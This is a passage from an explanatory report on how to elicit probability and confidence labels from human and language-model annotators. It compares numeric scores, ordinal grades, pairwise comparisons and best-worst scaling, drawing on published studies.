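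Software can also correct the probabilities afterwards. If a labeller is right on only 75% of the photos they mark as 90%, it can replace 90 with 75. But this requires many photos with known answers. Even 100 photos at the 90% level would leave a typical error of about four percentage points in the corrected figure, and the labeller's habits might change when the photos get harder.

### Round numbers, keypads and sliders

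The interface also changes the numbers people give. In *Computerized methods for collecting confidence ratings*, DeSoto (2015) had 96 students study 150 words and then take a memory test with 300 words, half of them new. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Half typed the number on a keypad, and the other half used a slider that started at 50.

| | Keypad | Slider |
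|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 78% | 50% |
| Multiples of 5, including multiples of 10 | 92% | 54% |
| Exactly 50 | 9% | 20% |
| Average confidence | 71 | 65 |

Nobody in the keypad group entered 61 or 71 in about 14,000 judgements. The slider produced more varied numbers, but students left it at its starting position of 50 about twice as often as the keypad group typed 50. A student who is 50% confident and one who clicks "next" without moving the slider give the same answer. The two groups took part at different times of the academic year, so the interface may not explain the whole difference.

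Rounding itself does little harm. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the other errors here. In DeSoto's study, confidence separated right from wrong answers equally well in both groups, with a correlation of 0.38 in each, so the extra digits from the slider added no measurable information about which answers were right.

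The slider's starting position is a bigger problem because it can record a false 50. DeSoto's laboratory later required participants to move the slider before they could submit an answer. He also suggested a line with no marker, on which people click the point they want. Keypads need a check for impossible values, since about 1.5% of keypad trials contained errors such as "900", probably meant as 90.

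### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people answer 50% to mean that they don't know. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50 in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Their two studies traced this to open questions, where people had to supply a number themselves. The excess disappeared when people could choose from a scale with the possible answers printed on it. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, attributed the excess to people using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to express not knowing, then giving it as a number.

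A few labellers who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort the probability of a rare class. Suppose the true chance that a photo shows a fox is 1%. If 80% of labellers say 1% and the other 20% say 50%, the average is 10.8%. A model trained on that label will learn a probability about eleven times the true one.

Labellers who spread 100 tokens over four classes will often put 25 on each when they have no idea which is right. A labeller who has good reason to think that all four classes are equally likely gives the same answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, examined a way to tell such cases apart. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. A labelling form could ask the same follow-up question, perhaps only when the answer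 is 50 or an even spread, so that it takes little time.

### Grouping the options

People also give different probabilities for the same event depending on how the question divides the possibilities. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's answers lean towards equal probabilities for the options listed. They suggested that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The effect was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

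A question's wording can suggest different sets of outcomes without listing them. Asking for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, while asking for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) used 603 Americans to repeat several such experiments from 2003. The average answer to the weather question was 32% with the two-outcome wording and 27% with the seven-outcome wording.

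The gap was larger for a question about a job application, even though participants had read part of a letter of recommendation for the candidate. The median answer was 70% with the two-outcome wording and 50% with the wording that suggested ten candidates. But Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference on a question about share prices. When participants chose between two bets instead of giving a number, 21% picked the uncertain bet with the two-outcome wording and 24% with the other, a difference that chance could explain. This is one null result with no real money at stake, but wording may affect stated numbers more than choices.

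In a labelling task, the list of classes plays the part of the wording. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of the person's evidence and an equal share for each option. With K classes, a simple version is:

stated probability = w × belief + (1 − w)/K

The weight on the belief is w. If w is 0.8, the labeller who believes the animal is a wolf with probability 0.55 will say 0.54 when the only choices are "wolf" and "not wolf", 0.49 with four classes, and 0.46 with ten. With four classes, "fox" gets a probability of 0.05, although the labeller is certain that the animal is not a fox. The result resembles a candidate set converted to an even split, but the error comes from the labeller's own judgement.

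Spreading tokens may invite the same error. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* reports an experiment where members of a college community divided financial aid among income brackets. Arbitrary changes to the brackets dramatically changed the share given to households earning up to $75,000, even though many participants received financial aid themselves. The action on the screen is much the same as spreading tokens, although the participants were dividing money according to need rather than dividing belief.

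If a project knows w, it can also use the formula to recover the belief, by subtracting the equal-share term and dividing by w. *Interior Additivity* reports preliminary evidence that a simple correction based on its model works. The correction becomes harder when labellers answer one item after another, because earlier answers can influence later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models answers to online and workbook questionnaires as pulled towards both equal shares and the person's earlier answers. A labeller who has just given "wolf" 90% on five clear photos might therefore start too high on the sixth.

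### One number with several meanings

Even without these biases, 70% from one person may not mean the same as 70% from another. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, asked professionals to read 14 political forecasts and write down the probability that each text gave to particular events, regardless of their own beliefs. The three main readers' numbers had a correlation of 0.70 on the 201 events they all rated. One reader's average was 0.71 and another's was 0.62 for the same texts. Three readers gave 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50 for whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq.

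Part of this variation comes from the vague language of the forecasts, so the study can't isolate differences in how people use numbers. Replacing numbers with words could also introduce variation. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8.

People may also have different kinds of uncertainty in mind. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* contrasts someone predicting the next bingo number, who thinks about how often each result would occur if the draw were repeated, with someone judging who committed a crime, who thinks about how good the evidence is. A labeller could treat a dark photo either way. "70% wolf" may mean that seven in ten animals with this outline are wolves, or that the labeller feels fairly sure about this one. A question such as "Out of 100 photos like this, how many would show a wolf?"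 at least makes clear which meaning to use.

### What averaging removes

Averaging works well against errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each labeller's number for "wolf" has a random error of about 10 percentage points, and all the numbers are also 6 points too low because the form lists many classes. With 50 independent labellers, the random error in the average shrinks to about 1.4 points, but the shared 6-point error remains. Rounding and personal habits with numbers will mostly cancel in a large group. Averaging won't remove the pull towards equal shares, or the effect of a common habit of typing 50 for "no idea" when the right answer is far from 50.

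Most projects have only a few labellers per item, so even personal habits may not average out. If one labeller always gives high probabilities and another always gives low ones, and each labels a different half of the photos, the labels in the two halves will differ in a way that has nothing to do with the animals.

The third premise is therefore right about shared distortions, but some of them can be corrected after averaging. Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. The team combined forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined probabilities further from 50%. Squaring the odds is one way to do this, and it turns 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) into 0.84 (odds of 49 to 9).

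This correction makes sense when people know different things, because several independent reasons to expect an event justify more confidence than any one of them. Labellers looking at the same dark photo mostly share the same evidence. If their average of 0.55 for "wolf" fairly describes an ambiguous picture, moving it to 0.60 makes the label worse. A project would have to test the correction on items with known answers, but truly ambiguous items often have none.

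### What coarser answers lose

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from the same tournament. Friedman and colleagues studied 1,832 people who answered 380 yes/no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't.

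They then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal grades and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its grade. With three grades, for low, medium and high confidence, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. Two grades amount to "probably not" and "probably". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across the questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Average original score | Seven grades | Three grades | Two grades |
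|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year, and they lost by far the most. Some of their percentage losses look very large because their original scores were close to zero. If a calibrated forecaster's probability is p and the software changes it to r, the expected Brier score rises from p(1 − p) by (p − r)². With seven grades, changing 0.55 to 0.50 raises the expected score by 1%, from 0.2475 to 0.25. Changing 0.02 to 0.07 raises it by 13%, from 0.0196 to 0.0222, although the absolute increase is almost the same.

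Grades of unequal width can reduce this loss. Friedman and colleagues tried the seven verbal categories that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, which have narrow grades at the ends for chances of up to 5% and at least 95%. The superforecasters' average loss fell from 40.4% to 6.1%, and their median loss from 10.2% to 1.7%. Much of the loss with equal grades came from not separating "unlikely" from "almost impossible".

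This difference matters in labelling because most classes are almost impossible for any given item. With seven equal grades, the belief (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) becomes (0.50, 0.36, 0.07, 0.07). The top two probabilities hardly change, but the fox, which the labeller had ruled out, now has the same probability as the coyote. With a thousand classes, giving 0.07 to every unlikely class would make the probabilities add up to more than 70. A coarse scale for labelling needs a separate answer for "impossible", or a first step in which the labeller removes the classes that don't apply.

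Rounding also helped with the most extreme forecasts. Rounding everyone's to seven equal grades improved the median Brier score by 0.5%, although it made the average 3.4% worse. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5%. This fits the evidence that many ordinary forecasters were overconfident near 0 and 100%. Rounding the superforecasters' extreme forecasts made them less accurate.

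An important gap in this evidence is that every forecaster gave a percentage, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study can't show how people would have answered if asked for a grade. They might have answered more consistently or thought less carefully. The researchers defend their choice by pointing out that nobody can score "high confidence" without first deciding what number it stands for.

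Words alone seem to be a poor substitute for exact probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how well 1,202 people's understanding of probabilities agreed with an official scheme that ties each phrase to a range of numbers. Numbers produced better agreement than words on all three measures, and adding words to the numbers did not improve it further. A form with ordered grades can at least print the numerical range beside each grade.

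A less exact format does not automatically remove the biases. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. Both bounds still shifted with how the options were grouped, so the reason to ask for coarse answers has to be that they save effort or improve consistency.

### Forecasters, expert panels and labellers

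In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation: Subjective but Scientific* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan defends asking people for probabilities. He accepts that careless questions produce biased answers but argues that a careful procedure can greatly reduce the bias. In the method he helped develop, experts first practise making probability judgements and review the evidence. They then give their judgements privately and discuss the differences with a trained facilitator. Finally, they agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer could hold after hearing the discussion.

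This is good evidence that people can give meaningful probabilities, but the method would be very hard to copy in an ordinary labelling project. Ten minutes of discussion for each of 10,000 photos would take each panel member about 1,670 hours. A labeller with a few seconds per photo can't review evidence or reconsider an answer, and has nobody to ask.

The forecasters also worked in better conditions. They volunteered, and about two thirds had a university degree. They could look things up and revise their answers, and the study included only people who had made at least 25 predictions in a year. Practice, teamwork and a one-hour training course predicted who gained from precision, but education and skill with numbers did not once the researchers took account of overall accuracy. A labelling project could provide an hour of training, at least for labellers who stay for weeks.

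Friedman and colleagues expected people to find it easier to judge the present than the future, which would favour labellers over forecasters, since the animal in a photo is already a wolf or a dog. Labellers also see the same classes repeatedly, which should help if the project provides feedback. The probabilities that Collins and colleagues collected from online workers were informative, since they partly matched the uncertainty of a much larger crowd.

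The untrained forecasters working alone are probably the closest match to ordinary labellers. They lost almost no accuracy with seven grades, about 6% on average with three, and 15% with two. If these results carry over, there is little reason to ask such labellers for a number between 0 and 100, but a yes or no would lose useful information, so ordered grades are an obvious alternative.

Exact numbers may well be worth collecting from specialists who get regular feedback. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many grades each person could use before further detail stopped bringing a detectable gain. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 grades, while the study's regression gives about 3.6 for an average man outside that group. These figures partly reflect how many questions each person answered, because small gains are easier to detect in longer records. A project can run the same test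 on its own labellers by collecting percentages for a few hundred items with known answers, rounding the percentages, and checking how much accuracy is lost.

### Language models as labellers

Projects increasingly use language models as labellers and ask them to state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

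This looks like human rounding, but Dai and Wang suggest that models may do it because they favour numbers that are common in their training text. Changing the scale weakened the tendency but didn't end it. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were multiples of five, down from 94%. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's answers fell clearly outside the range.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for all six models and for a seventh added for this comparison. The researchers scored each model on how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers, where a score of 1 means that confidence captures all the available information. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 with the 0–100 scale to 0.95 with the 0–20 scale, and LLaMA-4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The coarsest scale, from 0 to 5, gave the worst results for every model. Several of these models already have successors,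 and exam questions with one right answer differ from ambiguous photos. A project that uses a model as a labeller should therefore try several scales on its own items before treating the stated percentages as probabilities.

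## When ordinal grades and comparisons are more reliable

Untrained forecasters' predictions lost little accuracy when researchers rounded their percentages to seven grades, but the researchers hadn't asked the forecasters to use grades themselves. In other studies, researchers collected the same judgements in different formats and checked which format gave the most consistent answers.

A **numeric score** gives one item a number, such as 70 out of 100 for how much an animal looks like a wolf. Equal gaps between scores should mean equal differences, so 70 should be as far above 60 as 60 is above 50. An ordinal grade puts one item in an ordered category, but the steps between categories need not be equal. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the step from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may not equal the step from "moderately" to "strongly negative". In a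 comparison, the labeller judges which of two or more items has more of the quality. Many rating scales mix grades and scores. The labeller picks one of, say, nine ordered steps, and the researchers then average the steps as if they were evenly spaced.

### Split-half reliability

Researchers often measure consistency with **split-half reliability**. They randomly divide the answers for each item into two halves, calculate a score for every item from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this with new random splits and average the correlations.

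Suppose four labellers grade five photos from 1 to 9 for how wolf-like the animal looks. One random split gives these averages:

| Photo | Labellers 1 and 2 | Labellers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3.5 |
| E | 1.5 | 1 |

The two halves agree on the order except that B and C are swapped. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here B and C each move by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

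High reliability, like high agreement, does not prove that the answers are right. If photo A shows a husky and all four labellers take it for a wolf, both halves will still rank it first. Reliability is a better guide to quality when the target is a shared human reaction, such as how positive a word sounds, because there is no outside fact for the labellers to get wrong. Reliability rises with the number of answers, so a test of two formats is fair only if both get the same amount of data.

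### Sorted scores and direct comparisons

Direct comparisons can be more reliable than scores, even though a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values and a choice between two items has only two possible answers. A project that collects scores can sort them to get an order. By the data processing inequality, that order can't hold more information about the truth than the scores did. But this doesn't mean a project should always collect scores, because the inequality covers only an order computed from the scores, not comparisons that labellers make directly.

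The theorem is correct, but the argument also assumes that sorting people's scores produces the same errors as asking people to compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 workers each. Each task had two versions with the same questions, and each worker was randomly assigned one. In one version, workers answered each question with a number. In the other, they saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer.

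The researchers then checked which of two consecutive questions had the higher score, counting a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those they counted how often workers contradicted one another. A longer paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describes the same seven tasks but gives different figures for several of them. In each cell below, comparisons come first and scores second.

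| Task | Errors, 2014 paper | Errors, 2015 paper | Median time, 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6%, 18% | 6%, 17% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Ages from photos | 13%, 17% | 13%, 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17%, 46% | 17%, 20% | 84 s, 305 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40%, 46% | 40%, 42% | 144 s, 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20%, 31% | 20%, 29% | 66 s, 134 s |
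| Quality of taglines | 29%, 31% | 44%, 42% | 251 s, 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22%, 27% | 31%, 35% | 105 s, 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, sorted scores had more errors than direct comparisons in every task. In the 2015 figures, sorted scores had fewer errors for taglines, and the gap for distances shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. The advantage of comparisons for circles, ages and piano notes hardly changed, so the assumption behind the sorting argument does fail, though not by a consistent amount. The researchers' explanation is that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. Someone who sees two circles together can tell which is larger without knowing what percentage of the box either one fills.

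The times are for a whole task, and a worker who sees the questions in pairs may give only half as many answers as one who gives scores. Scoring took about twice as long in several tasks, so the time per answer may have been about the same.

### How noisy a comparison can be

Each comparison carries less information than a score, so comparisons have to be sufficiently less noisy to be more reliable. Both papers use a simple model in which every item has a true value. A score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the labeller perceives the true difference between two items plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and picks the item that seems to have the higher value. If the true values of two photos differ by 1, the labeller picks the right one 84% of the time when σ is 1 and 98% of the time when σ is 0.5.

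Suppose a project spreads n answers evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is σ_c²d/n. With comparisons, it lies between b₁σ²d/n and b₂σ²d/n, where b₁ and b₂ depend on the noise and on how widely the true values vary. This gives the condition in the 2015 paper:

- comparisons are better if b₂σ² < σ_c²
- scores are better if b₁σ² > σ_c²

The factor d/n cancels from both sides. So once there are enough answers for the formulas to hold, adding more answers or items does not change which format is more reliable.

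With ten photos, 450 answers can be either 45 scores per photo or ten comparisons for each of the 45 pairs. If the scores have a noise of 20 points, their average squared error is 400 × 10/450, or 8.9, so the typical error is about 3 points. If the comparisons have a noise of 8 points and b₂ is 4, then b₂σ² is 256. This is less than 400, so comparisons are more accurate, with a typical error of at most 2.4 points.

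The value of 4 is only an illustration, and the proven constants are far looser. If the true values lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison noise is 1, the bounds in the 2014 paper put b₂ at about 10,000. The score noise would have to exceed 100 before the theory guaranteed that comparisons do better, and fall below about 0.004 before it guaranteed that scores do. Almost every real project lies between these limits. The 2014 paper's practical advice is more useful, which is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

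The researchers also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times for three of the tasks. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three. Their score on Kendall's tau, another measure that is 1 for identical orders, was 0.55 against the other format's 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes. Comparisons also gave more accurate estimates of the values for distances and piano notes, but the two formats were almost equally accurate for spelling mistakes, where their noise was similar.

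Accuracy also depends on which pairs labellers compare. If they compare A with B, B with C, and so on down a chain, errors build up between the two ends. The 2015 paper shows that in the worst case, the total squared error for a chain grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. It grows only as fast as the square if labellers compare every pair, or compare every item with the same central one.

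Comparisons can show which photo looks more like a wolf but not whether any photo looks much like one, whichever pairs the labeller compares. This is because adding the same amount to every item's true value leaves every comparison unchanged.

### Best-worst scaling

**Best-worst scaling** gets several comparisons from one question. The labeller sees four items and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. The two choices therefore order five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times labellers picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

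Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale from −4 to 4. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. The researchers collected the same total number of answers in both formats, 20 per term. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten.

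A difference of 0.03 is small, and the two methods mostly produced the same order, since their scores had a correlation of 0.93 when all the answers were used. The gap was larger with five or fewer answers per term, which is closer to what most projects can afford, and much larger for complicated phrases. For 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. Such phrases probably have similar scores, which makes any order harder to reproduce, but this affects both formats.

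Individual workers were also inconsistent when using the rating scale. When workers rated 180 of the terms again, a few minutes to a few days later, they changed 37% of their ratings, by 1.27 points on average. They changed ratings more often when the gap was longer.

The 30% refers to the number of answers, though, and each best-worst answer requires reading four items and making two choices. Han and colleagues cite a study in which best-worst questions took about 4.5 times as long as choosing a category. If that held here, collecting 30% as many answers would take 35% more working time.

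A small recent study also favours comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well captions fitted pictures, compared pairs of captioned pictures, and compared two captions for the same picture. When the researchers turned the ratings into rankings, two raters agreed on 85% of the pairs on average. They agreed on 95% of the direct comparisons between different pictures and 90% of those between captions for the same picture.

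The items in the pairs behind the 95% were an average of 2.57 points apart in the original dataset, so most of the choices were easy and the figure can't be fairly compared with the 85%. Captions for a single picture were only 1.16 points apart, closer than the rated items were to one another, and agreement was still higher than for ratings. But this result comes from ten questions per format. A comparison took about 9.5 seconds and a rating 10.2, probably so close because people spent most of that time reading.

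### Where scores hold their own

Han and colleagues looked for a cheap format that could replace best-worst scaling in large collections. They had ten workers judge how positive each of 100 product reviews was, using six forms. Workers used a seven-point ordinal scale, a slider, or a blank line on which they clicked a point. Each came either as a single question or as separate questions for positive and negative feelings.

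The single slider and the single ordinal scale were the most consistent, and the single slider was also the fastest. Both had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that all the variation came from the items and none from the raters), compared with 0.64 for the blank line and 0.60 to 0.65 for the double questions. Removing the false 50s by replacing sliders with an unmarked line, as DeSoto proposes, may therefore make ratings somewhat less consistent.

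This does not overturn Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result, because Han and colleagues never tested whether a slider was more reliable than best-worst scaling for the same number of answers. They had workers do a repeated form of best-worst scaling, sorting the reviews into three groups and then sorting each group again until there were 27 groups in order. They judged the other formats partly by how closely their results matched that order. Han and colleagues concluded that a slider gives similar results for much less money, since each extra round of sorting requires paying for every item again.

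Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can be more useful than their order alone, even when people use the scale in completely different ways. Many researchers believe that only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping in such cases.

Suppose two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. Neither reviewer has ranked the papers, so someone who uses only rankings can do no better than toss a coin to pick the better one. Say the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.2. If the strict reviewer gets it, it scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.7. Choosing the paper with the higher score is therefore also right only half the time.

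But the gap between the scores is 0.7 when the higher one is right and only 0.4 when it is wrong. The gap is always larger when the higher score is right, provided both reviewers would score the better paper higher. Wang and Shah's rule therefore picks the higher-scored paper more often when the gap is large. One version picks it with probability (1 + g/(1 + g))/2, where g is the gap. In this example, that version is right 71% of the time when the gap is 0.7 and 36% when it is 0.4, or 53% overall. Wang and Shah proved that the rule is right more often than a coin flip however the reviewers distort their scores, as long as each reviewer's scores keep the papers in the right order. They also proved that no rule without randomness can guarantee this.

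The improvement can be tiny, and the proof assumes that people's scores imply the same order as their comparisons, an assumption that failed on Mechanical Turk. Wang and Shah say their setting is tasks like peer review, where people put real time into each judgement, rather than quick online work, which most labelling resembles much more closely.

### How many steps a scale needs

A project that grades items one at a time has to decide how many grades to offer. In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated people answering on scales with 2 to 100 steps and checked how well the answers matched the order of the people's true values. Each answer was the step containing the person's true value plus some random error from the question.

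When the error was the same for every scale, adding steps helped up to somewhere between five and ten, and made almost no difference after that. But people may find it harder to choose between 100 steps than between five. When Sun and colleagues made the error grow with the number of steps, the best scale had seven steps if the error grew slowly, five if it grew at a medium rate and four if it grew fast. These best numbers of steps depend on the growth rates the researchers chose, and nobody knows the rate for a given labelling task.

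Evidence from real people is mixed. Sun and colleagues discuss an experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues (2024), in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks. Answers on a continuous line correlated better with measures of mental health than answers on a seven-point scale. Still, the loss from using seven steps should be modest. According to a calculation that Sun and colleagues cite, using seven categories weakens a correlation by about 5.5%, and using 100 weakens it by about 0.1%.

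### From rating items to rating one's own doubt

Nearly all of this evidence is about qualities of items, such as how positive a phrase is or how large a circle is, but a confidence grade describes the labeller. Two people who look at the same dark photo may differ in how sure they are because one knows more about wolves. Their disagreement is then not a fault, but measuring split-half reliability across people would count it as error. A fairer test would be to ask the same person twice, although the second look might change how sure they are.

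A form could also ask labellers to compare their doubts, for example by showing four photos they have just labelled and asking which label they are most and least sure of. This would remove differences in how people use a scale, but none of the experiments above tried it. It would also leave out how confident the labeller is overall, since someone who is 99% sure of every label and someone who is guessing at all of them can give the same answers.

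Some evidence on confidence grades comes from the dataset presented in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026). Labellers read a short description and decided whether a second sentence was definitely true, definitely false, or neither. They later made the same decision from a picture instead of the description. They graded their confidence in each label from 1 ("not confident at all") to 6 ("very confident"). Five people labelled each of the 225 items in both versions.

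| How the five labels split | Average confidence, text | Average confidence, picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

The grades carry some information, since people were surest on the items where everyone agreed. But average confidence was only about 0.7 of a step higher on unanimous items than on 3–2 splits, and it varied by about half a step among items with the same split, so a single item's average is a weak sign of whether people disagree about it. People also stayed near the top of the scale even when they contradicted one another, so many of them were confident of different answers. Riedler and colleagues warn that labellers may use the confidence scale differently, but did not test for this.

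### What "likely" stands for

Radiologists often express confidence in words, such as "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude a fracture", and developers turn their reports into training labels. Developers usually assign each phrase a fixed probability, such as 90% for "high confidence". In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) object that one person may use a phrase for anything from 80% to 100%, and that different people understand it differently.

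They instead represent each phrase by a distribution of probabilities, which they fit to a survey of how radiologists understand it. As an illustration, they give "maybe" a symmetrical curve that peaks at 50% (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2). With that curve, the chance that "maybe" means something between 25% and 75% is only about 69%, a spread that a fixed 50% would not show.

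This representation makes it possible to check calibration without reducing each phrase to a single number. Each "maybe" counts partly towards the 40% cases, partly towards the 50% cases and so on, in proportion to the curve. Words can't be adjusted numerically, so the method recommends different words. For example, it might recommend that a radiologist replace "likely" with "maybe" in 30% of cases. The survey measures only how people understand the phrases, so checking calibration also requires knowing, or at least estimating, which patients had the disease.

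Another way to give phrases a value is to compare them. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, note that earlier attempts to have experts rate the phrases directly were unreliable because radiologists' ratings varied widely. They took 42 common phrases and had four language models judge which of two sentences expressed more certainty, using ten pairs of sentences for every pair of phrases. They then turned the results into a ranking with a rating system designed for competitive games. Six doctors judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the ranking on an average of 78% of them.

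The ranking runs from 7.07 for "less likely" to 43.44 for "most likely", but those values are not probabilities. To convert them, the researchers chose a probability for the phrase at each end and fitted an S-shaped curve through the two points. The comparisons determine the order of the phrases, but the probabilities also depend on the chosen endpoints. If "less likely" means 10% and "most likely" means 90%, a phrase at 30 on the ranking comes out at 64%. If the endpoints are 20% and 95%, the same phrase comes out at 79%.

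### Why averaging grades is unsafe

Suppose a form offers "unsure", "fairly sure" and "very sure", and the software stores them as 1, 2 and 3. One labeller, Ana, says "fairly sure" when she is 60% certain and "very sure" at 75%. Ben doesn't say "fairly sure" until he is 85% certain, or "very sure" until 99%. The other labellers each use the grades the way either Ana or Ben does.

| Who labels the photo | Their grades | Average grade | Average belief |
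|---|---|---|---|
| Two people like Ana | very sure, very sure | 3 | 75% |
| Two people like Ben | fairly sure, fairly sure | 2 | 85% |
| Ana and Ben | fairly sure, fairly sure | 2 | 72.5% |

The photo with the highest average grade is not the one its labellers were surest about. The other two photos have the same average grade, although the beliefs behind them differ by 12.5 points. Giving "fairly sure" a fixed value of 72.5% would be right only for the pair of labellers with one person of each kind.

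Averaging grades can fail even if everyone uses the words in the same way. For example, "unsure" might mean 50% to every labeller, "fairly sure" 60% and "very sure" 95%. If these grades are coded as 1, 2 and 3, one "unsure" and one "very sure" average to 2, which is "fairly sure", or 60%. But the labellers' average belief is 72.5%. The error comes from treating the steps as equally spaced, so adding more labellers will not remove it.

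A safer method is to convert each person's grades to probabilities separately before combining them, much as software can correct stated percentages. If Ana is right on 60% of the test photos she marks "fairly sure", the project can use 0.60 for that grade from her and a different number for the same grade from Ben. This again takes many test photos, so projects with only a few could start from the average for all labellers and adjust it only for people who clearly differ.

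Even a well-measured 0.60 for "wolf" leaves open how to divide the other 0.40 among dog, coyote and fox.

### Conditions that favour each format

Comparisons best suit projects that need to rank items on a single quality and have labellers who work quickly. Best-worst questions are worth trying if the items are hard to place on a scale and the budget allows only a few answers per item. For a very large collection, a single slider or a scale of about five to seven steps is usually better. Scores also suit careful reviewers, and any purpose that depends on how much of a quality each item has as well as on the order.

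Ordinal grades are a reasonable default for recording a labeller's own confidence, because they are simple and preserve the level of confidence, which comparisons lose. Printing a range of probabilities beside each grade should make Ana and Ben use the grades more similarly. If the project has items with known answers, it can use them to convert each labeller's grades to probabilities separately. Otherwise, it should store the original grades with an anonymous code for each labeller, so that they can be converted later.

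## Labels between a set and a distribution

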